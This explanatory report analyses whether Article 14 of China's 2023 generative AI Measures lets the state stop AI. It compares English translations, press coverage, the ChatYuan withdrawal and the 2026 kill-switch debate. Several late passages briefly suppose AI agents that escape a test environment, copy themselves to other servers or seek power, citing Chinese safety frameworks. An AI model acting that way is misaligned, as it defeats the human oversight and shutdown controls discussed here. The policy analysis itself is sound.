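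The best recent evidence for informal pressure comes from July 2026, when major Chinese companies switched off AI characters that users could create and talk to. Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). ByteDance also chose 15 July for switching off the characters in Doubao, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June. New rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July, which probably influenced the timing.

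Those rules are separate from the Measures and did not ban AI characters outright. They require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, assess the safety of their services and keep logs, according to Kiryanov's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. They also forbid virtual romantic partners for children. A company could reasonably decide that a feature with millions of user-made characters was too expensive to check.

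Doubao attributed the withdrawal of its personalized AI agents to "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, who thought the companies wanted to reduce the risk of misuse and spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Officials may have encouraged the decision privately, but no published order shows that they did. The companies withdrew particular features and kept Doubao and Qwen available as general chatbots.

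## How the rule was reported abroad and where the shutdown claim comes from

A few searches in English found no news report, legal commentary or post claiming that Article 14 lets the state shut AI down, though the claim may circulate on social media or in other languages. Several large foreign news organisations covered the Measures in the summer of 2023 without making the claim, and most of them did not mention the "stop generation" duty.

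### News reports in July and August 2023

Journalists mostly wrote about how far Beijing had retreated from the April draft. Reuters reported that the government had softened its tone, and Larry Catá Backer's law blog quoted the story on 14 July. Backer himself summarized Article 14 as a duty on providers to discover and remove illegal content.

Laura He reported for CNN, in *China takes major step in regulating generative AI services like ChatGPT*, that the rules now covered only services open to the public in China and no longer included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. In Bloomberg's *China Wants to Regulate Its Artificial Intelligence Sector Without Crushing It*, Zheng and Zhang (2023) called the final rules less onerous than the draft, though stricter than anything Western democracies were considering. Their article covered registration, security reviews, labels on synthetic images, lawful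 training data and complaints.

*China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* (Confino, Fortune, 2023) presented the rules as a possible model for other countries, especially on copyright and privacy. The Washington Times (2023) focused on the requirement to uphold socialist values and the ban on content that incites subversion. None of these four reports mentions "stop generation". Even the Washington Times, which presented the rules largely as a means of protecting Communist Party rule, did not describe a power to switch AI off.

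The news agency AFP came closer to Article 14. Its reporter, Teng, listed the prompt deletion of illegal content among the safety measures required of companies. In a separate passage on enforcement, Teng wrote that companies breaking the rules would receive a warning or face suspension. The report thus separated the provider's duty from the authorities' power, although it described the duty only as deletion.

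Many reporters skipped the duty, perhaps because it was hardly news. Chinese websites had been removing illegal content for more than two decades, whereas the changes made to the rules since April were new. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, judged in its commentary *China's censors back down on generative AI* that the CAC had rarely amended a regulation so heavily. If the duty had been a new power to shut down AI, reporters covering those changes would probably have mentioned it.

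He reported that the final version had removed language on punitive measures, including the fines. Someone who read only that might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the Measures no longer contained any penalties, but Article 21 still allows suspension orders.

The most suggestive remark came from the Indian technology site CXOToday, whose article *China off-the-mark with AI Rules* joked that, since the government is involved in most Chinese technology, it was just a matter of "turning a knob somewhere". But the same article said service providers were responsible for illegal content and for fixing the algorithm afterwards.

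More recent writing on state control of Chinese AI focuses mainly on controls before a product's release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reported that the registration and testing rules initially left some companies waiting months for approval. Hogue-Spears likewise traced the state's control over releases to Article 17 in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, published in a trade publication for compliance officers, and wrote that the Measures regulate "the service, not the model". Refusing to let a chatbot launch keeps it from the public just as switching it off does, but neither source bases the power to refuse a launch on Article 14.

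### English versions of Article 14

The Chinese phrase translated as "stop generation" has no object. The AGORA and Digital Policy Alert translations also omit it, while CYRILLA's adds one.

Other writers paraphrased the article, including the law firm Bird & Bird in Gong (2023), *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures*, and the business advisory site China Briefing in *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* (2023). Two Chinese state-run newspapers also summarised it for foreign readers, China Daily in Cao (2023), *Measures issued for managing generative AI services*, and Global Times in *China issues temporary rules targeting AI-generated content* (2023).

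| Version | Wording | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | "stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal" | providers | not stated |
| Digital Policy Alert | "ceasing generation, ceasing transmission, eliminating content" | providers | not stated |
| CYRILLA | "stopping its generation or transmission and removal" | providers | the illegal content |
| Gong | "prevent the generation of such content" | providers | non-compliant content |
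| China Briefing | "suspending content generation and transmission" | providers | "content" |
| Cao | "stop generating or spreading the content" | providers | the illegal content |
| Global Times | "terminated on the spot" | not stated | acts of generating or transmitting illegal content |

The first two versions are faithful to the Chinese, and each sentence begins with a provider finding illegal content. A summary that mentions only "halting generation" leaves out that condition and could sound as if the whole system has to stop.

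China Briefing's use of "suspending" adds to this risk. A company that had taken its image generator offline for a week might well announce that it was "suspending content generation". The Chinese text uses "suspend" (暂停) only for services and the plainer "stop" (停止) for content.

The Global Times sentence is the easiest to misread because it omits who must terminate the generation. "On the spot" also sounds faster than "promptly", the word used in the Measures. A foreign reader who knows that the Communist Party owns the newspaper might assume that officials would intervene. But the sentence is about acts of generating illegal content and doesn't mention closing a service. China Daily's version is clearer about the provider's role, although Cao wrote that providers "will be required" to stop, which could suggest that an official has to order it.

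The second paragraph of Article 14 may be even easier to misread. In Chinese, a provider may suspend or terminate the provision of services "to them" (向其), meaning to a user who breaks the law. AGORA's text ("suspending or concluding the provision of services") and CYRILLA's ("suspending or terminating services") both omit "to them". The start of the sentence makes the meaning clear, but the last few words on their own look like a rule about closing the whole service. Digital Policy Alert's translation leaves out the second paragraph, so its readers cannot compare the rule on content with the rule on users.

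### Other possible sources of the mistake

No source shows how anyone arrived at the shutdown claim, so the explanations that follow are inferences. The simplest is that people merge the provider's duty in Article 14 with the authorities' suspension power in Article 21. A hurried summary could turn the two into a single rule under which the authorities stop AI from generating.

The merged version is partly right, since a provider that keeps ignoring Article 14 can be ordered to suspend its service. The error is treating the first response to illegal content as the penalty for failing to respond.

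People may also be relying on the April draft, which would have let authorities terminate a service as well as suspend it. Some accounts of the final rules included details from the draft. Gong, for example, listed suspending users who violate "commercial ethics or social morality" as a current duty of providers. That ground was in the April draft, but the final Article 14 covers only illegal activities. Gong also described the draft's penalties as a fine and an order to "suspend or cease" services, but noted only that the fine had been deleted. A reader could reasonably think that the power to terminate a service had survived.

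Some readers may also take "provider" to mean the state. Headlines often use "China" to mean the government, its regulators or Chinese companies, so "China must stop generating" is easy to confuse with "China can stop AI". CXOToday's joke about the knob depends on this ambiguity.

The Chinese government's influence over technology companies does not come from Article 14, but it can make the difference seem unimportant. Zheng and Zhang wrote that these companies can't fight back when agencies reprimand and fine them, and often thank the government in public.

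### ChatYuan

The withdrawal of ChatYuan looks much more like what the shutdown claim describes than anything in Article 14 does. Yuanyu Intelligence, a Hangzhou company, launched the chatbot in early 2023 and took it offline within days. Zheng and Zhang described screenshots in which it called Russia's attack on Ukraine a "war of aggression", contrary to Beijing's position, and expressed doubts about China's economic prospects.

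Accounts differ on who decided on the suspension. Zheng and Zhang wrote that the company "pulled the plug", while the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun described the suspension as apparently forced. Both could be true if the company acted under pressure. The word "apparently" suggests that the Yomiuri was inferring this, and neither account shows whether an official gave an order.

Either way, the Measures cannot have been the reason, because the CAC did not publish even a draft until two months after the February withdrawal. If officials intervened, they must have used older laws or informal pressure. But someone who retells the story without its date could easily present it as an early use of the "stop generation" rule. Bloomberg included the story in an article about the Measures, though it gave the correct month.

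The company's next step is closer to the problem that Article 14 addresses. Its head, Xu Liang, told Bloomberg that machines cannot filter perfectly, and the company gave up on a ChatGPT-style product for a productivity service called KnowX. A small company may shut down a chatbot because it decides it cannot control the political answers well enough, even if no law requires the shutdown.

### The kill-switch debate of 2026

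The idea of a government kill switch for AI, meaning a mechanism or legal power to shut down an AI system quickly in an emergency, became much more prominent in 2026, particularly in the United States. People who came across Article 14 while this idea was being debated may have read "stop generation" with it in mind, although no source shows this.

Part of the debate grew out of an actual shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic. The department used export control law, which was not written for shutting down AI models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, and the restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Hogue-Spears. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises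 an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, calls the result a de facto global shutdown.

Politicians then proposed purpose-built kill switches. Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that AI systems can "go rogue", according to a hostile Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to advance plans for a switch that could shut down advanced models in emergencies, China Daily reported in *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

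American writers on the subject have complained that the term is vague. In an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the authors argued that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Researchers at CSET answered some of this in Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), *AI Kill Switches*. They define kill switches as systems that let organisations rapidly shut down processes believed to be contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. The table compares their account with the two Chinese articles:

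| Question | Article 14, first paragraph | Article 21 | Kill switch, as CSET describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it? | the provider | an authority | whoever controls the relevant technology, in some proposals on officials' orders |
| What stops? | illegal content | the related service | anything from one chip or network address to a whole data centre |
| On what ground? | the content is illegal | the provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | an ongoing harmful or unwanted incident |
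| How fast? | promptly | no fixed time | rapidly, during the incident |

CSET's definition is broad enough that one could argue Article 14 fits it. It includes narrow interventions, such as restricting a malicious user's access to a model through an API, which resembles what a provider may do to a lawbreaking user under the second paragraph of Article 14. A filter that cuts off an illegal answer in mid-sentence also stops an unwanted process quickly. In this loose sense, Article 14 could require a company to use a kill switch of very limited scope.

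Newsom and Lieu were concerned with dangerous AI systems, whereas Article 14 applies even to an obscene story written by a model that is working exactly as its user asked. An AI agent that escaped from a test environment and copied itself to another server might not trigger the article unless it also produced illegal content. Article 14 also does not require companies to build an emergency shutdown system in advance, and it does not give officials the power to order the use of one.

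Article 21 is closer to a government kill switch, but it works more like an ordinary business penalty. If the model itself caused an emergency, suspending the public service might not be enough, because the company could keep running the model internally.

Some contributors to the debate have made the opposite mistake to the shutdown claim, understating what governments can do. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, the American attorney Andrellos Mitchell states that no government has the legal power to halt a frontier AI system (one of the most advanced models) while it is in use. If that includes taking a public service offline, the statement is too broad, because Chinese authorities can do so under Article 21 and other laws. Mitchell's point that models can be copied beyond any one actor's reach is stronger.

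### China's plans for AI that escapes human control

China has policies on AI systems that escape human control, but they are separate from Article 14. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report published in The Straits Times, traces them to a safety framework from September 2024. That framework, issued under the CAC's guidance, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. An expanded version a year later added the principle of preventing loss of control. The report does not mention the 2023 Measures.

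The 2025 framework comes much closer to a kill switch than Article 14 does. According to Hogue-Spears, it calls for circuit breakers under human authority, but it is guidance and does not bind companies. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an October 2026 column by Thorbecke, discusses a Chinese framework that also warns of AI progress speeding itself up.

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. The Straits Times reported that developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Both the guidelines and Article 14 require the company to act, and a reader could confuse them because the guidelines partly resemble the sequence in Article 14, where a provider discovers a problem,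 stops it and corrects it.

The confusion is less likely in Chinese, which has separate words for these ideas. *给AI装上"关机键"没那么简单* (2026), an article the web portal Sina carried in October about the American debate, calls a kill switch a 关机键 ("off button") and uses 关停 for shutting down a system. Article 14 uses neither term.
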